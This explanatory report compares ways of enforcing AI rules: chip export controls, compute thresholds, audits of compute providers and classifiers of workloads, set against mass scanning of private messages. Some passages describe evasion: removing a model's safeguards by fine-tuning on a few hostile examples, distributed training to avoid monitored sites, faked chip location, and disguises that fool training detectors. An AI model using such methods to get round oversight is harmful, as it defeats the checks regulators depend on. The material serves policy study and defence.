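# Enforcing AI rules through hardware checks and provider audits instead of reading private communications

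## What do AI rules restrict, and what must an inspector see to enforce them?

AI rules are laws and government orders that limit who may build artificial intelligence, who may use it and for what purposes. Some cover chips, some cover the companies that develop AI models, and some cover the people who use chatbots. The evidence an inspector needs to tell whether someone is breaking a rule depends on the rule. A shipping record may be enough in one case and a test report in another, but sometimes the only proof may be a private message.

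### From rented chips to a chatbot

Suppose a young company wants to build a chatbot. It needs compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute on this scale comes from thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that provide the power and cooling they need. The company owns no chips, so it rents 10,000 of them for a month from a compute provider, a firm that hires out computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated this market outside China. Any job that a customer runs on a provider's chips is called a workload.

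The company's first workload is training. Its engineers pass an enormous body of text through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software adjusts the weights little by little until the network predicts the next word well. This process consists of arithmetic, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the company gets 40 per cent of that in practice, then 10,000 chips running for thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds) perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million operations, or roughly 10^25 FLOP.

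Once the model works, the company sells access to it. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model processes it and produces a reply. Running a finished model this way is called inference. A single reply takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but popular services answer requests from millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already accounted for most AI compute in 2024. The company is a model provider, meaning a firm that develops an AI model or offers one to users. A model provider can also rent out chips, as Google does.

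### Five kinds of rule

Rules on who may have chips are mostly export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and on 19 November 2026 it extended the restriction to remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip capability, added up over one data centre or several linked ones. The foreign companies are those that are headquartered,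 or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China. If the young company in the example had a Chinese parent, its month of rented chips could fall under this rule even though no chip crossed a border to reach it.

A second kind of rule depends on the size of a training run. The best-known threshold is in the EU's AI Act. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and it classes such a model as one with systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model in that class by decision, whatever its FLOP count. The article doesn't forbid runs above the threshold, but they bring extra duties. The threshold may change, since the Commission describes it as under review. The Machine Intelligence Research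 Institute (MIRI), a research group, favours an international agreement that would go further and ban large runs outright, and its *Summary* of ways to verify international agreements considers such a ban.

The EU threshold triggers a third kind of rule, which governs what a developer must test and report. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate its model, deliberately try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, and report to the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue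 must also publish a safety framework. A similar California law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days to report most incidents, and Illinois will add independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Rules on who may use a model are rarer, and the clearest case lasted less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the model provider Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June. During the same weeks, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small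 group of vetted partners (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

The last kind of rule covers what users themselves do. Since 6 February 2026, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has made it a crime to create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believes they consented. This applies even if the creator shows the image to no one, and asking for such an image is a separate offence even if no image results. The EU has addressed the same harm mainly through rules for companies. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, two new bans start on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the amending law (Council of the EU, 2026), a system made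 for another purpose is also banned if it can readily produce such material and its provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A deployer, meaning a professional user of an AI system, breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of making such material.

Each kind of rule leaves an inspector with a different fact to establish.

| What the rule restricts | What an inspector has to establish |
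|---|---|
| Who may have chips | Where the chips are, who rents them, and who ultimately owns the renter |
| How large a training run may be | How many operations went into one model, over every site and stage of its training |
| What a developer must test and report | Whether the tests took place, what they found, and whether an incident went unreported |
| Who may use a model | The identity, nationality or employer of the person behind an account |
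| What users may do | What a particular person requested or made, and often with what purpose or whose consent |

### Three places to look

An inspector can look for these facts in the content that passes through AI systems, in providers' records, or in the hardware.

In the example, content means the company's training data and code, and later its users' prompts and uploaded files and the model's replies. It is the most direct evidence of what somebody did. Under the UK law, a prompt that asks for a fake nude of a named neighbour may itself be the offence. But an image does not show whether the person in it agreed to it being made, a prompt does not show the nationality of whoever typed it, and conversations do not show how much compute went into the model that answered them. To find a prohibited prompt, a machine or a person must also examine other people's lawful ones.

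Provider records come from two sorts of company. One is the compute provider, which knows who pays and what they rent. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists what a data-centre operator can ordinarily see of a customer's work: the number and type of chips, the times of use, and the volume of internet traffic. Chips that serve users need constant internet traffic, whereas chips in a training run typically draw on data stored nearby, so the two workloads tend to look different from outside. The bill also shows the most computing the customer could have done. Ten thousand chips rented for 30 days make 7.2 million chip-hours, which at full speed could yield at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The customer therefore cannot have trained a model that needs 10^26 FLOP on these machines in that month. The figure does not show whether the customer trained one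 large model or ten small ones, or simulated the weather, and it leaves out chips rented elsewhere.

A model provider also holds user accounts, payments, test results, incident logs and internal safety decisions. An auditor who wants to know whether a company ran a required test would start with these records. But the company under inspection usually writes them, so they may be incomplete or false, and the company may decline to hand them over. Under the American remote-access rule, if a data centre refuses or is unable to give enough information about its customers, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

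Hardware evidence depends less on a company's word. MIRI describes inspectors who visit a data centre to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. It also describes remote checks that estimate a chip's location from the delay in signals it exchanges with several servers at known places. Power draw and network activity can suggest whether a workload is training or inference. Some chips can also produce attestations, which are signed statements about their identity and the software they have loaded. None of this discloses what a model's users write or who ultimately profits from the work. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake a location, and that a developer who expects inspectors at large data centres has a reason to spread a training run over many small ones.

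Some hardware checks require access to content. One MIRI proposal would have data centres log their workloads and then re-run a sample on machines that both sides trust. That would be strong evidence about what the chips did, but a re-run needs the customer's code and data, which may be secret.

### Content and usage records

Content is what a message, prompt, file or data set says. Usage records are everything else that a provider holds about a job or an account, such as chip-hours, power draw, network traffic and payment details. With a telephone, the conversation is content and the itemised bill is a usage record. When a customer of the chatbot company types "my employer has not paid me since March", that sentence is content. The count of 40 prompts sent from the customer's account on a Tuesday night is a usage record, as is the record of payment by card.

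Some data look like usage records but come from content inspection. Suppose a model provider runs software over every conversation, labels some of them "possible fraud", and gives a regulator only a count of the labels. The regulator has read no conversations, but the software had to read them to produce the labels, and content inspection includes reading by machine. The classification therefore depends on how somebody obtained the data as well as what the data look like.

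Many users regard their prompts as private communications. They ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, marriages and legal trouble, expecting that no other person will read what they write. They also paste in emails from friends and colleagues, who never agreed to share them, and businesses enter contracts and unpublished code. A prompt is perhaps less like a sealed letter than like something said to a bank or a clinic, because the model provider's computers must process it to answer it, and the provider may keep a copy, but the user still expects it to go no further. Customers do appear to care about the copies. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and it acknowledged that the policy caused real problems with customers. The EU's amended AI Act states that Union law on privacy and the confidentiality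 of communications applies to personal data that anyone processes in connection with the Act's duties.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about activity, with or without suspicion, as when a compute provider tracks its large customers' chip-hours. Verification is narrower. An inspector tests a claim, or a condition set by a rule, against evidence. One such claim is "We use these chips only for inference." Enforcement is the response to a violation, or whatever prevents one. In New York it can mean a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the American chip rule it can mean denying a data centre its licence.

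A law can provide for one function without the others. Making a fake intimate image is a crime in Britain, but the section that creates the offence sets up no duty to scan prompts. Prosecutors can act when evidence reaches them, for example from a victim. They must start proceedings within six months of having enough evidence, and no later than three years after the offence. California's incident reports, by contrast, are chiefly for monitoring. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) records the legislature's findings, which justify the reports as a way for government to notice dangerous capabilities and respond to them.

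The order against Anthropic shows what can happen without the middle step. It restricted foreign nationals, so compliance depended on each user's nationality, and the company cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls for checking users' nationality.

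## When can checks on machines and companies replace reading messages?

A government that wants to avoid reading private messages needs other evidence to settle whether someone broke its rule. For the largest AI models, the most promising evidence is the compute that goes into them. People can copy data, code and finished models almost for free without taking anything from the owner, whereas chips are physical goods that someone has to make, house and power.

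### The argument from compute

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues set out a detailed argument for regulating AI through compute, based on four of its properties. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and estimate operations. Its supply is also concentrated, since very few firms make the chips.

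A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China has a domestic supply chain, which the paper described as still emerging in 2025.

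The argument then runs as follows:

1. Nobody can train a model at the frontier without a very large amount of compute.
2. Few organisations have that much, and a regulator can find out which ones and cut off their supply.
3. Whatever the rule forbids leaves traces in their buildings or their records.
4. So the regulator can enforce the rule by watching those organisations, and can leave millions of other people alone.

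Whether frontier training needs scarce chips may change as technology develops, and some rules can already be broken without leaving traces in a data centre. Sastry and colleagues accepted both limits. They expected that small specialised models with dangerous abilities would need other measures, and they advised governments to exclude small-scale computing from the controls.

### The alternative: scanning everyone's messages

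The best-documented example of the opposite approach, reading messages, is a regulation against child sexual abuse online that the European Commission proposed in May 2022 and that opponents call Chat Control. According to Mondaq's *Where Does The UE Proposal On Combating Children Sexual Abuse Online Stand?*, the original text would have let a court or independent authority order a messaging company to scan what its users send, for up to 24 months when looking for abuse images and 12 months for grooming (an adult approaching a child online for sexual purposes). The orders could cover services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. On those services, the scan would have to happen on the user's phone before the message is encrypted, a method known as client-side scanning.

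The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning after concluding that it could not win enough support.

An exemption from EU privacy rules currently lets companies scan unencrypted messages if they choose to. It lapsed on 3 April 2026 and was revived in July. Kosmo's *EU gibt grünes Licht für Chat-Überwachung* reports that 314 members of Parliament voted to reject the Council's text and 276 voted against rejection, but rejection needed 360 votes at that stage. The revived exemption runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted content, including content that a phone is about to encrypt. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan under the voluntary scheme, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der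 Überwachung* (2026).

As of early December, negotiators have no deal on the permanent law and plan to meet on the 8th. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an anoni.net community overview that draws on a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. Parliament's negotiators would allow only searches for known material, aimed at particular users and with a judge's permission, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. A later leak shows that Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, has proposed making the voluntary exemption indefinite and adding compulsory orders against individual users or parts of a service (HeadTopics' *EU Council presidency wants to expand mass surveillance*).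 The German Bar Association warns that the Irish text would also remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages, which could allow client-side scanning again.

More than 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. They object that people can get round the scanners or trick them into accusing somebody innocent, and that client-side scanning defeats the purpose of encryption. They also fear that governments would later use the tools for other purposes, according to Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* Their objection about error matters most for a comparison with chip checks. They say nobody can currently build a reliable detector for new images or grooming with error rates "below a few percent", according to TechRadar's *Over 600 scientists urge EU lawmakers to halt private message scanning*.

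### Why a rare offence swamps a scanner

An error rate of a few per cent is too high for a scanner that reads every message to find a rare offence. Suppose people send 10 billion messages a day and one in 10 million is illicit, which makes 1,000 illicit messages a day. A scanner that catches 90 per cent of them raises 900 correct flags. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent messages, it raises about 10 million false flags, so only about one flag in 11,000 is correct.

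Someone then has to review the flags. At 30 seconds each, 10 million flags would take more than 10,000 people a full eight-hour day, and they would spend nearly all of it reading the messages of people who had done nothing wrong. This harms those people's privacy even if no one is accused. Current EU rules require a person to confirm a suspicion of grooming or new abuse material before the company reports it.

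These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, for which estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. The Commission has repeatedly put it at one image in 50 billion, according to Root.cz's *Data Evropanů skenována softwarem od Palantiru*. The same article reports research by Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, that found errors for up to 10 per cent of images, especially those that show only a face. Both figures are for software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Detectors for new material and grooming have no such list to compare with, so they must classify the content itself.

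| Assumed false-alarm rate | False flags a day | Correct flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent, in line with the scientists' "a few percent" | 300 million | 900 |
| 0.1 per cent, as in the example | 10 million | 900 |
| 1 in 50 billion, the Commission's figure | One every five days | 900 |

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, a 2023 reply to an earlier letter, pointed out that critics had predicted many false positives from PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprint-matching tool, and that these had not appeared after years of use. That is a fair point about known images, though a count of wrongful accusations would not include innocent pictures that a reviewer opened and dismissed. PhotoDNA's record is much less reassuring about grooming detection, where software must interpret a conversation.

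Scanning only named suspects, as Parliament prefers, changes these figures. If a judge approves a search of 1,000 suspects who each send 50 messages a day, and one message in 100 is illicit, the same scanner finds 450 of the 500 illicit messages sent each day and wrongly flags about 50 others. But police need to suspect somebody first. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, told TechRadar that the problem is too large for searches of individual suspects alone.

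Checks on data centres also produce fewer false alarms because there are few sites to check. If 1,000 sites hold enough chips to matter and a monthly check wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, there are ten false alarms a month, even though that error rate is ten times the scanner's. Inspectors can visit ten buildings, and a mistake takes up some of a company's time and may expose some commercial secrets.

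### Chip exports and large training runs

Export rules are the easiest case because they concern physical objects. Chatbot histories don't help establish whether a chip is in a forbidden country. But paperwork alone is not enough to locate a chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping documents to hide their destination. Investigators may well want to read suspects' emails, but they don't need everyone else's to begin investigating. Where a rule covers rented chips that never move, investigators need the data centre's customer records instead.

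The method works almost as well for limits on large training runs. In a far-reaching example, Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A university department or a small firm could own such a cluster, but few individuals do.

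Inspectors at the declared sites could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and require slow cables between chips, all without reading users' messages. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow connections can answer users' requests but is of little use for training a large model.

The draft treaty does call for content inspection in one case. Before a training run between the two thresholds, the developer must give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all its training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include health records, banking data and other personal information, and they propose access logs and a ban on removing data from the site. Even a rule about the size of training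 runs can therefore lead to staff reading files, because the drafters also want to know which methods a developer uses, and they can't learn that by counting operations.

### Duties on developers and limits on who may use a model

Hardware checks reveal little about whether a company tested its model properly. Measuring compute helps the regulator identify which companies the rules cover, but the proof of compliance is in the companies' own records. Auditors can usually examine these records without reading users' conversations. However, an incident report may be about a single conversation, and an auditor who doubts the company's account of it may ask to see the original.

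A larger gap is that customers can undo a compliant developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which as few as ten hostile examples were enough, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. No compute threshold could catch a job that small. The company that runs the service might catch it by checking the examples the customer has to upload, but that would mean inspecting content.

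Enforcing rules on who may use a model requires identity records. A provider can check a passport or a company register when somebody opens an account, without reading any prompts. This replaces message reading quite well, but it means collecting identity documents from a great many lawful users. It works only while the model stays on the provider's computers.

### What people do with models, and models on private machines

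The case for replacing message-reading with checks on machines and companies is weakest for rules on what users may do. A chip performs about the same number of operations and draws about the same power whether it is making a fake nude of a neighbour or a picture of an invented person on a beach. Records of chip-hours therefore cannot prove an offence that depends on what the picture shows and whether the person shown consented.

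A regulator can avoid general scanning by requiring the provider to build safeguards into the product and testing them with its own prompts. These safeguards can include filters on private chatbot use, though such filters are themselves a form of content inspection. The regulator can also wait for a complaint and then investigate one person. But someone must discover the harm before complaining, so a person who makes a fake image and never shows it to anyone will probably go unpunished.

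Open-weight models make such checks harder. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, change it and run it without asking the company again. By 2025, according to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account for a provider to close and rents no chips for a cloud company to count. Gomes also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

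Withdrawing models that people have already downloaded is not realistic, and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't attempt it. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had public weights. The draft would let people keep using them and prohibit only further training above 10^23 FLOP. That is far more computation than many everyday uses require, and far more than Qi and colleagues needed to remove safeguards.

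Message scanning also misses images that somebody makes on a laptop and never sends. The client-side scanning that the EU has debated checks only what people send. To catch the maker, a government would need software that monitors what the computer itself does, which is more intrusive than anything in the EU talks. Gomes instead proposes building checks into the chips that run open models, but acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties are problems for the plan.

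### Would a halt on AI development need mass surveillance?

Supporters of a halt argue that inspectors could enforce it by watching data centres and ignoring homes and offices, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips. Critics say that enforcement would mean watching everybody, since AI is software and software can run anywhere. The supporters' argument is a good one for the technology of 2025. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the treaty draft would leave unmonitored, needs about a week for a training run of 10^22 FLOP, so it would need about two years for one of 10^24.

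But training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years and less than 10^22 in a little over four. By then, 16 chips could train it in a week, and the developer would not have to report the run. To keep the same assurance, the treaty's authorities would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters threefold every year, from 16 chips to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues conclude that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

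The threefold figure is an average, and progress can jump. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer alone, the network design behind today's chatbots, with cutting computing needs 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A jump of that size might give inspectors little warning.

A second way to avoid the data centres is distributed training, in which a developer splits one run across many small sites that exchange updates over the internet. Ten clusters of 16 chips, each cluster small enough to escape monitoring, could in principle finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks on about $5 million of hardware. This estimate assumes the sites lose no time waiting for one another. With slow connections they would lose a good deal of time, though better methods would reduce the loss. The draft forbids owners from linking small clusters for this purpose, but an inspector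 would first have to discover that ten ordinary-looking sites were working on the same model.

Compute limits are also less effective once a dangerous model exists, because the regulator must then control what people run as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues accept that this would take more invasive measures. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of doing research that would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. Leading labs have since given AI a growing share of their research, which makes that judgement less reassuring.

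### Watching researchers instead

The drafters would respond to falling training costs by restricting the research that causes them. Their treaty would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on distributed training that could take place outside monitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. Officials would sort restricted research into a "controlled" class, which governments would monitor, and a "prohibited" class, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

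Checks on computing hardware don't work for ideas about more efficient algorithms, because an idea needs no large building and nobody can count it or stop it at a port. The draft therefore proposes checks on people. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes those who break the ban. For international checks, the United States and China could interview researchers who work near the restricted topics or used to work on them, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. The treaty's staff could track where these researchers work. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside selected high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories.

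Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the group is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But the count depends on who is included. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and they put the number with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. They also concede that a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, so authorities worried about small projects would have reason to watch many more people.

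The draft's list of methods for checking on researchers does not include reading their messages. But the list is open-ended, and a separate article invites countries to use their intelligence services, which routinely intercept communications. The draft also relies on whistleblowers, whom it would protect from retaliation and offer asylum. If someone inside a secret project is willing to talk, they can reveal it without anyone reading private messages.

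Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is worse, because it may leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, and that narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency would lower the risk of abuse. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near and likely to be fatal may accept that trade-off. But it still involves watching some people, because inspecting data centres alone cannot enforce a ban that includes research.

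## What can a compute provider report without opening its customers' files?

Limits on large training runs depend heavily on the companies that rent out chips. A regulator rarely deals with an AI developer from day to day, but a compute provider bills its customers, keeps their machines running and can switch those machines off. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should use this position, much as they use banks to look for money laundering.

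### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its buildings, machines and networks so that nobody steals a customer's model or data. As a record keeper, it records who its customers are and how much computing they use. As a verifier, it checks what customers have told it. As an enforcer, it refuses, slows or cuts off service to customers who break the rules.

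Suppose the young chatbot company says it will use its 10,000 rented chips only for inference. The provider records the chip-hours, as it would for any customer. It compares the pattern of use with the company's statement and finds that the job looks like training. If the law requires developers to notify the government before a large training run, the provider can pause the job until the company proves it has done so.

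Reporting to the government is a separate duty. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider release its records only in response to a warrant or a similar legal demand. A law could require a report on every very large training run. Customers keep much more privacy when the records stay with the provider than when the government receives them regularly.

Compute providers can easily close an account, but they can't block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Their security is usually good enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

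### The records that providers already hold

To find out what providers collect, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small companies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers already keep most of the records the researchers would use for regulation, and they do so for ordinary business reasons.

| Record | Main business use | Can the customer falsify it? |
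|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses, login times | Billing and fraud checks | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Maintenance | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Performance tuning, at some providers | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
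| Code, training data, model settings | None, since providers don't normally collect them | Not applicable |

Some customers rent "bare metal", a machine with none of the provider's software on it. The provider then has trouble measuring how busy the chips are, though it still controls the network around them.

A university computing centre keeps much the same logs. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), Samsi, Weiss and colleagues published records of processor use, memory use, file activity and physical conditions from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wanted to help operators schedule jobs, save energy and predict failures. They also listed detecting policy violations as a use, so the idea of policing a cluster through its maintenance logs predates most AI regulation.

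### Estimating how much training a customer could have done

The estimate for the chatbot company's month of training is, more exactly, 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. It is the product of four numbers: 10,000 chips, each chip's peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the 40 per cent of that speed that the job achieves (its utilisation), and the number of seconds in 30 days.

The provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it charges for both. It also knows which chip it supplied and can look up that chip's peak speed. However, chips run faster when a program uses less precise numbers, and the provider may not know which precision the customer chose. It has to guess the utilisation unless it measures how busy the chips are.

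Near a legal threshold, a small error in the utilisation guess can change whether the estimated total crosses it. At 38 per cent utilisation the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, while at 39 per cent it rises to 1.01 × 10^25.

The provider also has to guess how much of the total went into one model. Engineers try out many designs before the final training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that a project may use two to four times as much compute as that run. On that assumption, the chatbot's final training run used 2.6 to 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the experiments don't count toward the EU threshold, the chatbot is well below it.

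Many AI chips have built-in counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, so a provider that can read these counters doesn't have to guess the chips' utilisation. But the counters can't show whether every operation belonged to the same model. A provider can therefore show more reliably that a customer stayed under a limit than that the customer exceeded it.

### How software can tell training from other work

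Workload classification means trying to infer what kind of job a customer is running from its physical and network traces. It is possible because training involves steps that inference does not. In both, the chips pass data forward through the model to get an output. In training, they then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and update the weights. The speed of the update depends mainly on the speed of the chip's memory, so the chip's power draw drops briefly during this step.

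Heim and colleagues outline a process that a provider could follow:

1. The provider lists the hardware set-ups it rents out that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. There may be only a few.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on those set-ups, records the power draw, network traffic and chip activity, and labels each recording with the type of job.
3. It writes simple rules from the recordings, or uses them to train a classifier, which is a program that learns to sort new examples into categories.
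4. When a customer asks for one of these set-ups, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the job is.
5. The classifier examines the job as it runs. If the result contradicts the customer's statement or is uncertain, staff investigate.

A large training run in 2024 would have stood out because it had little internet traffic and used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with the chips exchanging data in regular patterns.

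### What the 95 per cent figure measures

Writers on this subject most often quote an accuracy figure of 95 per cent, from work on the MIT cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100 chips, which are now several generations old. The jobs covered ten families of neural network: four for images, two for language, and four for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. With variants, there were 26 types to tell apart.

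In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on seven readings from each chip: its temperature, its memory's temperature, its power draw, how busy the chip was, how busy its memory was, how much memory was free, and how much was in use. Their best classifiers identified the type of neural network correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

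This result is weaker evidence for regulation than it sounds. Every labelled job was AI training, so the test didn't measure whether the classifiers could distinguish training from inference or a weather simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, which is a different task. The researchers also ran the jobs themselves, and nobody tried to hide anything. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. The description of the test suggests that recordings from one job could appear in both the classifiers' training data and the test data, which would inflate the score.

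Heim and colleagues pointed out that real customers use more varied software and hardware than the researchers did. They also warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a provider has to report its suspicions to a regulator.

### Newer chips and customers who hide what they are doing

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a classifier could distinguish AI training from other work using nine readings that chips already produce, taken once a second. The tests covered 162 different jobs on nine models of Nvidia hardware, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The classifier labelled half-minute stretches of activity and was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. Rahman works at MIRI, which wants limits on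 training, so the institute has an interest in the method working.

A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would be far too high if the provider reported every flag. A month contains 86,400 half-minutes, so an innocent job that ran all month would produce about 2,600 false flags. The provider would have to look at the pattern over hours or days instead. That works if the errors are random, but if one kind of inference resembles training, the provider will repeatedly flag the same innocent customer. Few customers rent thousands of chips, though, so the provider can call the ones it flags.

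Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining it after each round on the disguises it had missed. To simulate a new disguise, they left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family alone. It caught 95.2 per cent of the disguised work on average, or 92.2 per cent when they included evaders who knew how the classifier worked. Detection fell below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families, and below 50 per cent for the most successful one. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught that disguise every time.

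The other study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), measured electricity from outside the chip. The researchers clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

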